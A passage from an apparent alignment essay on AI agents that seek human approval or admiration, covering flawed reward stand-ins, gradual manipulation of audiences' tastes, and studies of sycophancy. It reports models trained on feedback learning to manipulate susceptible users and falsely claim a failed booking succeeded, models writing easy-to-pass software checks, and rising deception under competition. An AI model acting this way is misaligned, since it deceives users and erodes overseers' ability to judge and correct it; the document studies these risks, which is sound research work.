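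The stand-in could judge almost every plan correctly and still fail in this way, because the agent takes the plan with the highest score. Suppose the stand-in scores one plan in a million above honest work even though people would detest that plan if they understood it. If these mistakes are scattered at random, an agent that considers 1,000 plans has about a 0.1 per cent chance of including such a plan. If it considers a million, the chance is about 63 per cent, and with ten million, including one is nearly certain. A more capable agent searches more widely, so it needs a more accurate stand-in to be equally safe.

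More training data might not make the stand-in accurate enough. Demski gives the example of teaching a machine what counts as building a bridge from cases that people have labelled. The machine might learn what a bridge is, or it might learn to recognise whatever people label as a bridge. The second will always fit the examples at least as well, because people labelled all of them. Similarly, engineers could train the stand-in on plans that people had rated, hoping it would learn what people would approve of if they understood the plans. It could fit the same data by learning which plans get high ratings from people who don't understand them.

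Demski suggests asking people about invented cases that would separate the two ideas, such as a bridge in a world where nobody labels anything. But people could answer only if someone explained the machine's concepts to them, which he considers a large problem of its own.

Even a stand-in that copies people perfectly can't judge plans they don't understand. Byrnes imagines an agent inventing new nanotechnology that considers exploring "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances", a phrase he made up to be meaningless to the supervisor. If the stand-in rejects everything unfamiliar, the agent can't do much that people couldn't do themselves. If it lets unfamiliar plans through, some may change people's judgment, as the tutors do. People can often judge a result without understanding the method, but they can't do that with the tutors, because the result is a change in their own judgment.

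### People whose tastes keep changing

People also change their minds without anyone manipulating them. Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, developed a mathematical framework for this. The standard model of a learning agent is a Markov decision process, in which the agent's actions move the world from one state to another and a fixed reward function scores each step. Carroll and colleagues replace the fixed function with a family of them, one for each set of tastes that a person might have:

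*R*_θ(*s*, *a*, *s*′)

This is the score that a person with tastes θ gives to action *a*, which turns state *s* into state *s*′. The person's tastes can change over time, including through the agent's actions. In the worked example, people score the agent's plan to alter its audience at −10 with their present tastes and at 100 with their altered tastes. The framework records both scores, but designers still have to decide which one the agent should act on.

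Carroll and colleagues compared eight natural definitions of what an agent should aim for in this situation. Each either risks allowing undesirable influence or makes the agent too cautious to be practical. An agent that wants admiration faces the same choice, and some obvious answers have the following drawbacks.

| Whose tastes score the plan | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| People's tastes at each moment | The agent gains by making people easier to please |
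| Their tastes at the end | The agent gains by altering them before then |
| Their tastes at the start, permanently | The agent opposes changes of mind that people would be glad of |
| Every set of tastes they might have, unanimously | The agent can hardly do anything, including teach |

An agent permanently bound by the judgment of people living in 1700 would have had to oppose much that their descendants value. An approval-directed agent avoids this by consulting its current audience before each action, but it can then change that audience gradually. Suppose we measure people's devotion to the agent from 0 to 100. They would reject a plan to raise it by ten points at once, but they would hardly notice a rise of one point a year. After a century, their devotion would have gone from 0 to 100 without anyone disapproving of the next step, even though the people at the start would have hated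 the result.

The dialogue between the pessimist and the optimist in Byrnes's *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* covers a similar possibility. The pessimist worries that an agent that respects social norms but has a goal they forbid will gradually shift the norms until they allow it. The agent might do this unintentionally, just as human culture has drifted for thousands of years with very little planning. The optimist replies that nobody was in charge of human culture, but a single agent with great foresight would notice where its actions were leading and could object to the whole pattern. In the worked example, today's audience would have to judge the next hundred years of the plan as well as the next step, which again requires a stand-in that understands them.

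Experiments since 2024 show both sides of this. For *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and their colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate susceptible users. When only 2 per cent were susceptible, the models learned to pick them out and behaved properly with the rest. The researchers also used another language model to screen out bad replies during training. This helped in some cases but led to subtler manipulation in others, as one would expect from a flawed stand-in.

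The other experiments are more encouraging. In 2025 Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a training method called MONA, which is close to Christiano's idea. An overseer rates each step by how promising it looks, and later results don't affect the reward for that step. In one test, a language model wrote checks for software and then wrote the software. Ordinary training taught it to write checks that were easy to pass, and MONA prevented this. But an agent trained this way can use only as much foresight as its overseer has, as Demski had feared. The tests also involved short tasks and an overseer the agent could not alter.

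### Alex and Hugh

Byrnes doesn't think Christiano's training methods would produce a very powerful agent, but he wants to keep the idea of approval-directed agents because he thinks human pride works in much the same way. His example is Alex, who is proud of his honesty. Byrnes supposes that Alex's pride comes from admiring Hugh, who values honesty.

Suppose Alex would love Hugh's approval and is sure he could get it by tricking Hugh into thinking him honest. The real Hugh would be impressed, but as soon as Alex considers the trick, he imagines Hugh being appalled by it. Approval Reward responds to thoughts as well as events, so that imagined reaction feels bad immediately. Alex therefore tends to drop the plan, because the imagined Hugh judges it before the real Hugh has been deceived.

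Byrnes takes this as evidence that an intelligent mind can work like an approval-directed agent. He doesn't claim to know how to build one, and he concedes that Alex might go ahead with the trick if he had strong enough reasons. The imagined verdict is one of several motives for Alex, who also wants the real Hugh's admiration.

A small extension of the worked example shows how strong the imagined verdict would have to be. Suppose an agent gives weight *w* to what its imagined audience thinks now and weight 1 − *w* to the admiration it will get later. Honest work is still worth 6. Altering the audience is worth

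−10*w* + 100(1 − *w*) = 100 − 110*w*,

which is less than 6 only if *w* is above about 0.85. If altered people could admire the agent ten thousand times as much, so that their score was a million instead of 100, *w* would have to be above 0.99998. A person who deceives a friend can't gain anything on that scale, so human pride has never had to withstand such a temptation.

Pride could still restrain the agent if the two motives didn't simply add up. The agent might reject any plan that would disgust its imagined audience, or it might stop valuing additional later admiration past a certain point. Byrnes's optimist makes a related argument about Sympathy Reward, a drive to see other people happy. If the drive is far too strong, the agent will force pleasure on everyone, and if it is far too weak, it will have no effect, so there should be a useful range in between. The pessimist partly accepts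 this but points out that nobody knows where the range is. If the motives do add up, the range may also narrow as the agent becomes more powerful.

### Does pride survive unlimited power?

Alex and Hugh have roughly equal power, and the pessimist suspects that this is why Alex behaves well. Byrnes says that when he is tempted to lie, he pictures himself getting caught and feels ashamed. The pessimist argues that he pictures this only because he could be caught. A superhuman agent could find lies that it couldn't imagine anyone discovering, and then nothing would keep it from telling them.

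The optimist concludes from the same experience that Byrnes is protecting his idea of himself as honest and correct, which he could fail to live up to in private as well. Byrnes worries about getting caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't much mind. But he is hardly bothered by contradicting people in public when he is sure he is right, even if he knows they will think less of him. Someone who simply feared disapproval would be more bothered by contradicting people than by getting caught in the lie.

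If the pessimist were right, fear of discovery would protect people only for a while. A ruthless agent that feared getting caught would wait until it had a very good plan. Pride in being honest would give it a reason to reject even that plan.

The pessimist argues that even sincere pride depends on contact with other people, because people stop behaving well when they are isolated. They may need to occasionally earn approval or get caught. The optimist suggests that engineers might find whatever makes this contact necessary and adjust it. Byrnes himself concludes that some virtuous motives can survive extreme inequality of power, but only if the agent acquires them in the right way.

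His evidence is one person's account of his own motives. That makes it plausible that such pride exists, but it can't show how long the pride would last without equals. People who are honest when nobody can catch them learned to be honest among people who could catch them, and they still meet such people every day. An agent that nobody could stop might not meet anyone who could shame it for centuries.

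The optimist also notes that people sometimes try to live up to Jesus or a cartoon character. That desire gives them no reason to brainwash the character, who doesn't exist. The pessimist answers that some people write themselves into fan fiction so that their hero can compliment them. The optimist dismisses this as very uncommon, but the same habit is a serious weakness in an agent. An imagined judge has whatever opinions its creator gives it, so an agent that found its judge too strict might gradually imagine a more lenient one.

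### An imagined judge with nobody to correct it

The computer scientist Wei Dai raised the same difficulty in a comment on Byrnes's account of Alex and Hugh. If imagined approval drifts from what is actually good, he wrote, there seems to be "no feedback loop to correct it". The real Hugh can tell Alex when he disagrees, but a cartoon character never will, and neither will a stand-in that the agent no longer compares with real people.

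Wei Dai also doubted that imagined approval motivates people much. He wanted to know how to get better philosophy and long-term strategy, and he couldn't think of anyone in those fields motivated mainly by the imagined approval of fictional or historical figures. As far as he could see, people in those fields were trying to impress other living people.

Byrnes replied that he wasn't offering a plan and that what people mainly do didn't matter to him. He argued that if even a few people sometimes act on their self-image when they're sure that nobody will find out, or that those they care about most will despise them for it, then brains are capable of it and he can try to work out how. This is a fair answer to the doubt about how common the motive is, but it doesn't answer the objection about feedback, because somebody can sincerely and bravely live up to an imagined judge who is wrong.

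Real people's opinions could be used to keep correcting the imagined judge, but the agent can influence those people. Byrnes describes a general form of this problem as a dilemma. Suppose a system labels things for the agent as good or bad, honest or dishonest, and these labels shape its gut reactions to its own ideas. If the labels keep coming, new technology will eventually create situations in which they no longer match what the designers meant. If the labels stop, the agent's reactions will stay the same while the world and its own understanding change, until the reactions no longer mean what they once did.

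For an agent that wants admiration, the training labels are people's reactions to it. If it keeps learning from them, changes in its real audience will eventually change the imagined audience that scores its plans. For example, if it does something that makes people less critical, its imagined audience will become less critical too, and the next such plan will score higher. If it stops learning, its imagined audience will be people from the year it stopped, who will have to judge plans for technologies and ways of life they had never heard of.

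Byrnes finds both options unacceptable and says he has gone back and forth between them. He now leans towards continuing to update the agent's reactions, because people already update theirs, and he hopes the agent would use its foresight to protect the values that mattered to it. But in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, he argues that Approval Reward gives people no particular wish to keep their present values. They mostly want whatever desires would impress their friends and idols, and if those people admire someone who changes, they are glad to change. An agent with the same drive might welcome changes to its values that its designers had relied on it to resist.

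Everitt and colleagues discuss another way for an agent to keep learning from people without gaining by influencing them. The agent goes by what people would have said if it had followed some fixed, harmless policy, such as staying idle. Altering people gains it nothing, because the verdict that counts is still the one they would have given unaltered. This would work well over a few weeks. After three hundred years, though, hardly anyone alive would also have been born if the agent had stayed idle, so it would be seeking the approval of people who had never existed. It would also have to work out what they would have been like, with no way of checking.

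Everitt and colleagues note that even an agent that only wants accurate information about what people want might interrogate them by force. So an agent with no wish to change what its admirers think could still endanger them while finding out what they think.

### Pride that starts from what the agent likes

Byrnes thinks an agent's pride will hold up better if it starts from something the agent already enjoys. His example is Bob, a proud wine connoisseur. Byrnes calls Bob's pride "person-first" if it came from copying his friends and favourite celebrities, who think wine is wonderful. He calls it "desire-first" if Bob loved the taste of wine to begin with. In that case, people who talked about wine excited Bob, so he came to admire them and enjoyed thinking that they would admire him too.

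If an agent's pride is person-first, engineers can choose whom it admires, perhaps by having it recognise Hugh on video. But they can't choose which of the things Hugh likes the agent will learn to care about. As with the robot and the secret reward button, the agent is likely to learn to come across well to Hugh. Byrnes also expects it to learn to seem honest before it learns to be honest, because seeming honest immediately affects how people react. He thinks the agent would end up with an ordinary appetite for status and be happy to "lie, cheat, and steal to gain approval".

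Byrnes would try to get desire-first pride by making the agent dislike confusion and enjoy understanding things. He hopes it would then take pride in being clear and truthful with other people, which is how he explains his own honesty. He describes the result as a disagreeable nerd who keeps arguing when other people seem wrong. Such an agent would have less reason to want to alter its audience, because it would get no satisfaction from praise for ideas it knew were wrong.

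Byrnes is unsure how a private pleasure turns into pride. He used to think it happens because people mistakenly assume others share their enthusiasms, but a very intelligent agent would soon correct that mistake. He now suspects that thoughts about oneself and thoughts about other people interfere with each other in some way that greater knowledge wouldn't remove. He admits the plan looks convoluted, and says he hates it and expects it to fail, but every alternative he can think of seems worse to him.

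Even if the plan worked, an honest agent could still announce that it was about to alter everyone, explain how, and do it. To rule that out, it would also have to take pride in respecting what people want. This is partly why Byrnes would keep some of the wish for real people's approval, which he thinks brings a respect for democratic fairness as well as sycophancy and brainwashing. He doesn't know how to balance the two.

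Desire-first pride also changes what protects people. An agent that cared mostly about being right would, like Adam Smith's mathematicians, have little need of admirers, so people's safety would depend on what else it was proud of.

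## Can seeking admiration harm an audience that is left free?

Suppose the agent never threatens or lies to anyone, never alters a mind, and never creates beings to admire it. Anyone who tires of it can ignore it. Its admirers are then free by most of the standards philosophers have proposed. They could still end up worse off than if it had never tried to impress them, and less able to tell whether it deserves their admiration. Similarly, if a restaurant's cook adds a little more sugar every year because the plates come back clean, the regulars' health and palates suffer even though nobody forces them to eat there.

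An agent that seeks admiration could harm people it leaves free by pandering to their existing tastes, or by shifting those tastes towards whatever it can easily supply. It could also do so much for them that they stop practising the skills they need to judge it.

### Choosing the popular option

Case, Bae and Maner (2018), in *To lead or to be liked*, studied what leaders do when their group prefers one option but another would work better. They ran five experiments with 1,110 people in all. In the first three, prestige-minded leaders deciding in private chose what they thought would help the group perform best, but in public they chose what the members preferred.

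These leaders pandered even though they had their own view of which option was better. A statistical analysis linked their private choices to a wish for the group to do well, and their public choices to a wish for approval. In the last two experiments, the researchers put people into a prestige-seeking frame of mind instead of measuring how much they already cared about prestige. Those people also put popularity ahead of performance. A desire for dominance did not have this effect.

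These leaders made better decisions when nobody was watching, but only because they also wanted their group to succeed. People usually worry about the reverse in artificial agents, that they will behave well only while someone is watching. A designer who gave an agent a prestige drive would have to add the desire for the group's success separately.

A small example with invented numbers shows when pandering pays. Suppose a town asks the agent to design its schools. Parents want a curriculum that raises marks quickly, and the agent knows that a slower one would leave their children better educated at thirty. The quick curriculum would earn it 8 units of admiration. The slow one would earn it 5 now and another 6 later if people came to see that it had been the better choice. If *d* is the chance that they see this, the slow curriculum is worth

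5 + 6*d*,

which is more than 8 only if *d* is above 0.5. An agent that cared about nothing except admiration would therefore give good schools to a town that could recognise them and flashy ones to a town that couldn't.

Such an agent might also avoid telling people they were wrong. According to the University of Michigan (2020), a later study by Case found that prestige-minded leaders become hypervigilant when they must criticise their followers. These leaders may take a slight smile as insincere, or a neutral face as hidden disapproval. A superhuman agent would probably read faces more accurately, but it would then know exactly how much admiration it lost each time it told people an unwelcome truth.

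### Moving people's tastes

An agent that panders leaves people's tastes as they are, but it could gain more admiration by changing them. Suppose it can write a moving song in a second but needs a month to produce an important scientific idea. It would get more admiration for its effort if people cared more about songs and less about science. It could shift their tastes this way just by giving away wonderful songs, and children who grew up with them might never become curious about physics.

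People might also ask the agent what they ought to value. Jiménez and Mesoudi suggest that people's tendency to copy many of an admired person's habits could help explain why they listen to actors and singers on other subjects. Someone who admired the agent for its cures might also ask it what to read, how to bring up a child and which achievements deserve respect.

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* that a truthful, non-coercive system that does what people intend can still change what they intend. In their simulations, an AI that could affect people's values changed those values drastically even when its influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences.

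A weak influence can have a large effect if it always pushes the same way. Suppose someone is nudged one unit forward or backward at random, 10,000 times. Most of the nudges cancel out, and she typically ends up about 100 units from where she began. A push only a tenth as strong, repeated 10,000 times in one direction, would move her 1,000 units. But parents, churches and advertisers also push steadily rather than at random, so neither this example nor the simulations can show how far an actual agent would move anyone.

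Mitelut and colleagues propose fixed limits on how much an AI may influence people's values. They also want designers to assess people's agency, meaning their control over their present and future, separately from whether they are getting what they want. An AI that measured only satisfaction could gradually narrow people's choices while they remained satisfied.

Not every change of taste is a harm. Stravinsky's *The Rite of Spring* provoked an uproar at its premiere in 1913, and later audiences learned to love it. But Stravinsky could not crowd out every other composer, and people who disliked his music could easily find something else. If one agent supplied nearly everything that people admired, they might lose an interest they would have valued and have nothing to remind them of it.

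### Losing the skills needed to judge

The agent could also weaken people's judgment without trying to change their tastes. Mathematicians can judge a proof partly because they have spent years attempting proofs of their own. If the agent proves every interesting theorem first, fewer students will have a reason to spend those years, and after two generations few people may be left who can tell whether its mathematics is any good.

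Some evidence of this comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI at four centres in Poland, before and after the centres introduced AI to point out suspicious growths. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of these patients before the AI arrived and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The researchers did not assign patients at random, so differences in the patients or in the doctors' workload may explain some of the fall.

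Chess suggests that people don't always give up a skill when machines surpass them. A computer beat the world champion in a match in 1997, and people kept playing because they enjoy it and want to beat one another. But many of the skills people use to judge experts are more like checking a tax return than playing chess, and few people would keep them up for pleasure.

A loss of skill would also make pandering more attractive. If parents in the town stopped teaching their children themselves, they would find it harder to recognise a good curriculum, and *d* might fall from 0.7 to 0.3. The slow curriculum would then be worth 6.8 instead of 9.2, and the agent would switch to the quick one even though its motives had not changed.

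### Admiring what nobody can copy

Even people who kept up their skills might be unable to judge an agent far more capable than they are, depending largely on what it is doing. Anyone who knows the rules can see who won a chess game, and a mathematician can sometimes check a proof she could never have found. It is much harder to judge a policy whose effects will take fifty years to appear, or a new theory of ethics.

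People can learn from superhuman skill in some fields. Shin and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professional players of the board game Go between 1950 and 2021. After superhuman programs appeared, the players made better decisions and tried more new moves. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and these players had spent their lives studying it. Most people couldn't learn a superhuman agent's methods in biology or engineering by watching it work.

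If people defer to a skilled person in order to learn from him, they have much less reason to defer to someone they can't copy. But Price and Van Vugt (2014) argue in *The evolution of leader–follower reciprocity* that followers give leaders prestige to repay them for benefits. People could admire a superhuman agent for this reason without being able to copy or understand anything it did. However, they can repay only the benefits they notice. If the agent gave them a cure without bothering to look for a better one, they would never think less of it for that.

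People who can't assess a skill directly also go by indirect signs. Jiménez and Mesoudi list several, including confidence, job titles and wealth, and note that people can fake some of them. They consider generosity especially hard to fake, presumably because it normally requires a sacrifice. But a superhuman agent could give away a fortune without missing it, so its gifts would be weak evidence of either skill or goodwill.

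The other main sign is how everyone else behaves. Jiménez and Mesoudi describe an experiment by Atkisson and colleagues (2012) in which people designed virtual arrowheads for a hunting game. Players could see how long others had looked at each design, and they tended to copy the ones that had received the most attention. Once they could also see the designs' scores, they gave attention and scores about equal weight, although attention had nothing to do with success in this game.

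### How a crowd settles on a leader

When people defer to whoever others defer to, a group can end up following someone few of its members have judged for themselves. Morgan, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *Human prestige psychology can promote adaptive inequality in social influence*, measured how strong this tendency is. They recruited 800 people online, in 80 groups of ten. In each round, participants saw 80 blue and yellow dots for one second and said which colour was more common. The majority colour always had 42 dots, and people were right about 65 per cent of the time.

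Participants did ten rounds alone. In the next 40, each gave an answer and then had to copy a member of the group, with a bonus for being right. A table showed how often others had copied each member so far and how accurate that member had been recently. Depending on the group, the accuracy figure covered the last one, three, five or ten rounds.

Arizona State University's *From leadership to influencers* (2026) reports that a few people soon had most of the influence, and that in many groups one or two people shaped most of the decisions. The groups' average Gini score was 0.47, on a scale where 0 means everybody was equally popular as a model and 1 means a single person had all the popularity. The paper likens this to the income inequality of many modern societies.

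This happened partly because people were so sensitive to popularity. Morgan and colleagues estimated that the influence a person gained from prestige was proportional to the number of times others had copied her, raised to the power of 2.76. If others had copied Ann twice as often as Ben, she gained nearly seven times as much influence from prestige as he did, and was even more likely to be copied in the next round.

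Morgan's team also built a computer model of 400 individuals who chose whom to follow. When only prestige mattered, a power of 1.5 was enough for the whole population to end up following one individual. Distance between individuals weakened this effect by keeping a popular individual from influencing everyone. A superhuman agent could talk to everyone at once, so distance would barely limit its influence.

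In the experiment, when people could see ten past results, they gave accuracy about two and a half times as much weight as prestige, and skilled players tended to become popular. When they could see only one past result, they gave prestige more than three times as much weight as accuracy. The link between skill and prestige was then much weaker, and several poor players became popular.

One result is weak evidence of who is the better player. Suppose one player is right 65 per cent of the time and another 55 per cent. In a single round, only the better player will be right about 29 per cent of the time, and only the worse one about 19 per cent. Otherwise they will get the same result. People therefore relied most on popularity when the crowd had the least information about whom to follow. An audience that could understand only a fraction of what an agent did might be in the same position.

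*Prestige and dominance-based hierarchies exist in naturally occurring human groups* found that members' prestige in established groups was unrelated to their knowledge of the task. Morgan and colleagues suggest that their own results might explain such findings, since prestige can track skill only if people know enough about how well others are doing.

The experiment exaggerates some of this because participants had to copy somebody, even if they trusted their own judgment more. Morgan and colleagues also think that following prestigious people is usually worth the risk. In a simulation where sensitivity to prestige could evolve, it settled at about the level they had measured in people. Some societies also have customs that limit prestige. For example, a successful Aché hunter may leave his kill outside the camp for others to discover. But this custom works only if the hunter cooperates,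 and an agent that wanted prestige would have good reason not to.

A superhuman agent would often be right, so following it would often be sensible. But its popularity would become poor evidence of its merit. If 600 people in a town admired it, and 590 of them relied on the judgment of the ten who had studied its work, the agent would need to impress only those ten. If the ten were mistaken, the other 590 would repeat their mistake, even though their admiration was sincere and free.

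### Systems trained to please

Language models trained on people's approval offer some evidence of what happens when a machine learns to please an audience. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, and the models learned to single out the few users they could manipulate. In one test, a model tried to book a ticket and the booking system failed, but the user couldn't see the failure. Users tended to react badly when the model admitted it, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to discourage the user from travelling, for instance by asking whether she really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

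The trained models often scored no worse on standard tests for flattery and toxic language than before training, and sometimes scored better. The models were small, and Williams and colleagues concede that some of their simulated users behaved unrealistically. Their work is now mainly of historical interest as an early demonstration of what training on people's ratings can produce.

A milder case reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version praised users' ideas and endorsed their doubts and anger with little regard for whether they were justified. OpenAI withdrew it within days. OpenAI later said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the training that kept flattery in check. Users who tried the update before its release had seemed to like it, but some expert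 testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off.

Competition for an audience may add to the problem. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small open models write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Twenty simulated people each chose the message they preferred from a pair, and the researchers trained the models on the winning messages. In one version of the training, the models also learned to predict the audience's reasons. The researchers instructed the models to stay truthful, and a separate model checked their messages against the source material.

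This table pairs each gain with the change in deception by the same model, because El and Zou's abstract combines figures from different models and training methods. The table covers the version that used the audience's reasons.

| Task and model | Deceptive messages before training | Deceptive messages after training | Contests won against the untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.9% | 1.3% | 50.5% |
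| Sales, Llama | 2.3% | 2.6% | 55.9% |
| Elections, Qwen | 5.7% | 7.2% | 53.0% |
| Elections, Llama | 5.1% | 6.4% | 54.9% |
| Social media, Qwen | 1.7% | 4.8% | 57.5% |
| Social media, Llama | 7.8% | 5.5% | 52.4% |

El and Zou's most striking result is a 188.6 per cent rise in disinformation in Qwen's social media posts, from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent. They also checked for populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour. Across both models and both training methods, harmful content rose in 18 of 20 comparisons. The exceptions were Llama's social media posts, which became more popular and less deceptive, so a model can win over an audience without misleading it more.

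The audiences in this training were simulated, but El and Zou also tested one result on people. They showed participants pairs of product descriptions by Llama, one from before training and one from after, and asked which made them more likely to buy. People chose the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases (56 per cent), close to its success rate with the simulated customers.

Neither study shows what flattery does to real people's judgment. Myra Cheng, Cinoo Lee and colleagues examined this in a study of sycophantic chatbots, released in 2025 and published in 2026. They found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did, even when those actions involved deceiving or harming someone. In their experiments, some participants discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot. Those who got flattering replies became more convinced they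 were right and less willing to make amends.

The same people rated the flattering replies as better, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again, even though it had impaired their judgment of their own conduct. The experiments tested only brief exchanges, so they do not show how long the effect lasts or whether it builds up over years.

Training these systems on approval made them more likely to give the kinds of reply that people had rated highly. This doesn't show that the systems want approval, let alone prestige. The results are better evidence about audiences than about the systems' motives, since they show that people often reward flattery and that training on those rewards can teach a system to flatter. An agent that really wanted prestige could also use flattery to win admiration, but it might care whether its admirers were good judges.

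### Would the agent rather teach its audience?

An agent that valued competent admirers could educate its human admirers instead of building better judges. It might then work against the decline in their competence that pandering and loss of practice would cause.

Research on human leaders gives this idea some support. In his 2017 review, *Dominance and Prestige*, Maner reports that prestige-minded leaders tend to put the good of the group first and to encourage strong relationships among their subordinates. He attributes this to their wish to stay on good terms with people, since respect and admiration depend on it. He says they only sometimes put approval ahead of the group's goals.

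Whether it pays to teach depends on how well the agent's work would stand up to expert judgment. Suppose that 600 of a town's 1,000 people admire the agent, and that it counts each of them as 1. It could spend 100 units on teaching everyone to judge its work, after which it would count each admirer as *k*. If the work is excellent and 900 people would admire it once they understood it, teaching is worthwhile when

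900*k* − 100 > 600,

so *k* has to be above about 0.78. The agent would gain even if it valued expert admirers no more than ignorant ones. If the work is merely showy and only 200 people would still admire it, *k* has to be above 3.5. An agent that deserves admiration therefore has a much stronger reason to teach than one that doesn't.

Teaching also takes time, so an agent that cared only about what people felt now would gain nothing from lessons that took ten years to show their benefits. A teacher also has to tell pupils when they are wrong, and Case found that prestige-minded leaders dread doing this. Pupils may resent criticism for months before they are grateful for it, and some are never grateful.

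The gap in ability could also be too large for teaching to help much. If ten years of study allowed people to follow only the simplest parts of the agent's work, they would judge the rest hardly any better. The agent might then do better to build minds that could understand all of it, unless it particularly wanted human admirers. Teaching makes most sense in fields like Go, where people can follow superhuman play well enough to improve, and medicine, where they can learn to compare treatments by their results.

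Even a good teacher can be selective. A wine merchant who sells only Burgundy may run excellent classes on how to taste it. His pupils become better judges of Burgundy and buy more of it, but they learn nothing about the wines he doesn't stock. An agent could likewise teach people to judge whatever it did best. This would educate them while shifting their tastes in its favour, and they would probably be grateful for both.

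Whether an agent that seeks admiration gains by teaching people depends on the subject. An agent that was brilliant at medicine but poor at predicting how its inventions would change society would gain by teaching people to judge medicine, but lose by teaching them to judge its predictions. A superhuman agent might do most things well, so the education it offered could be better than any that people have now. But unless it also wanted to know where it was wrong, it would have least reason to teach the subjects people most needed to catch its mistakes.
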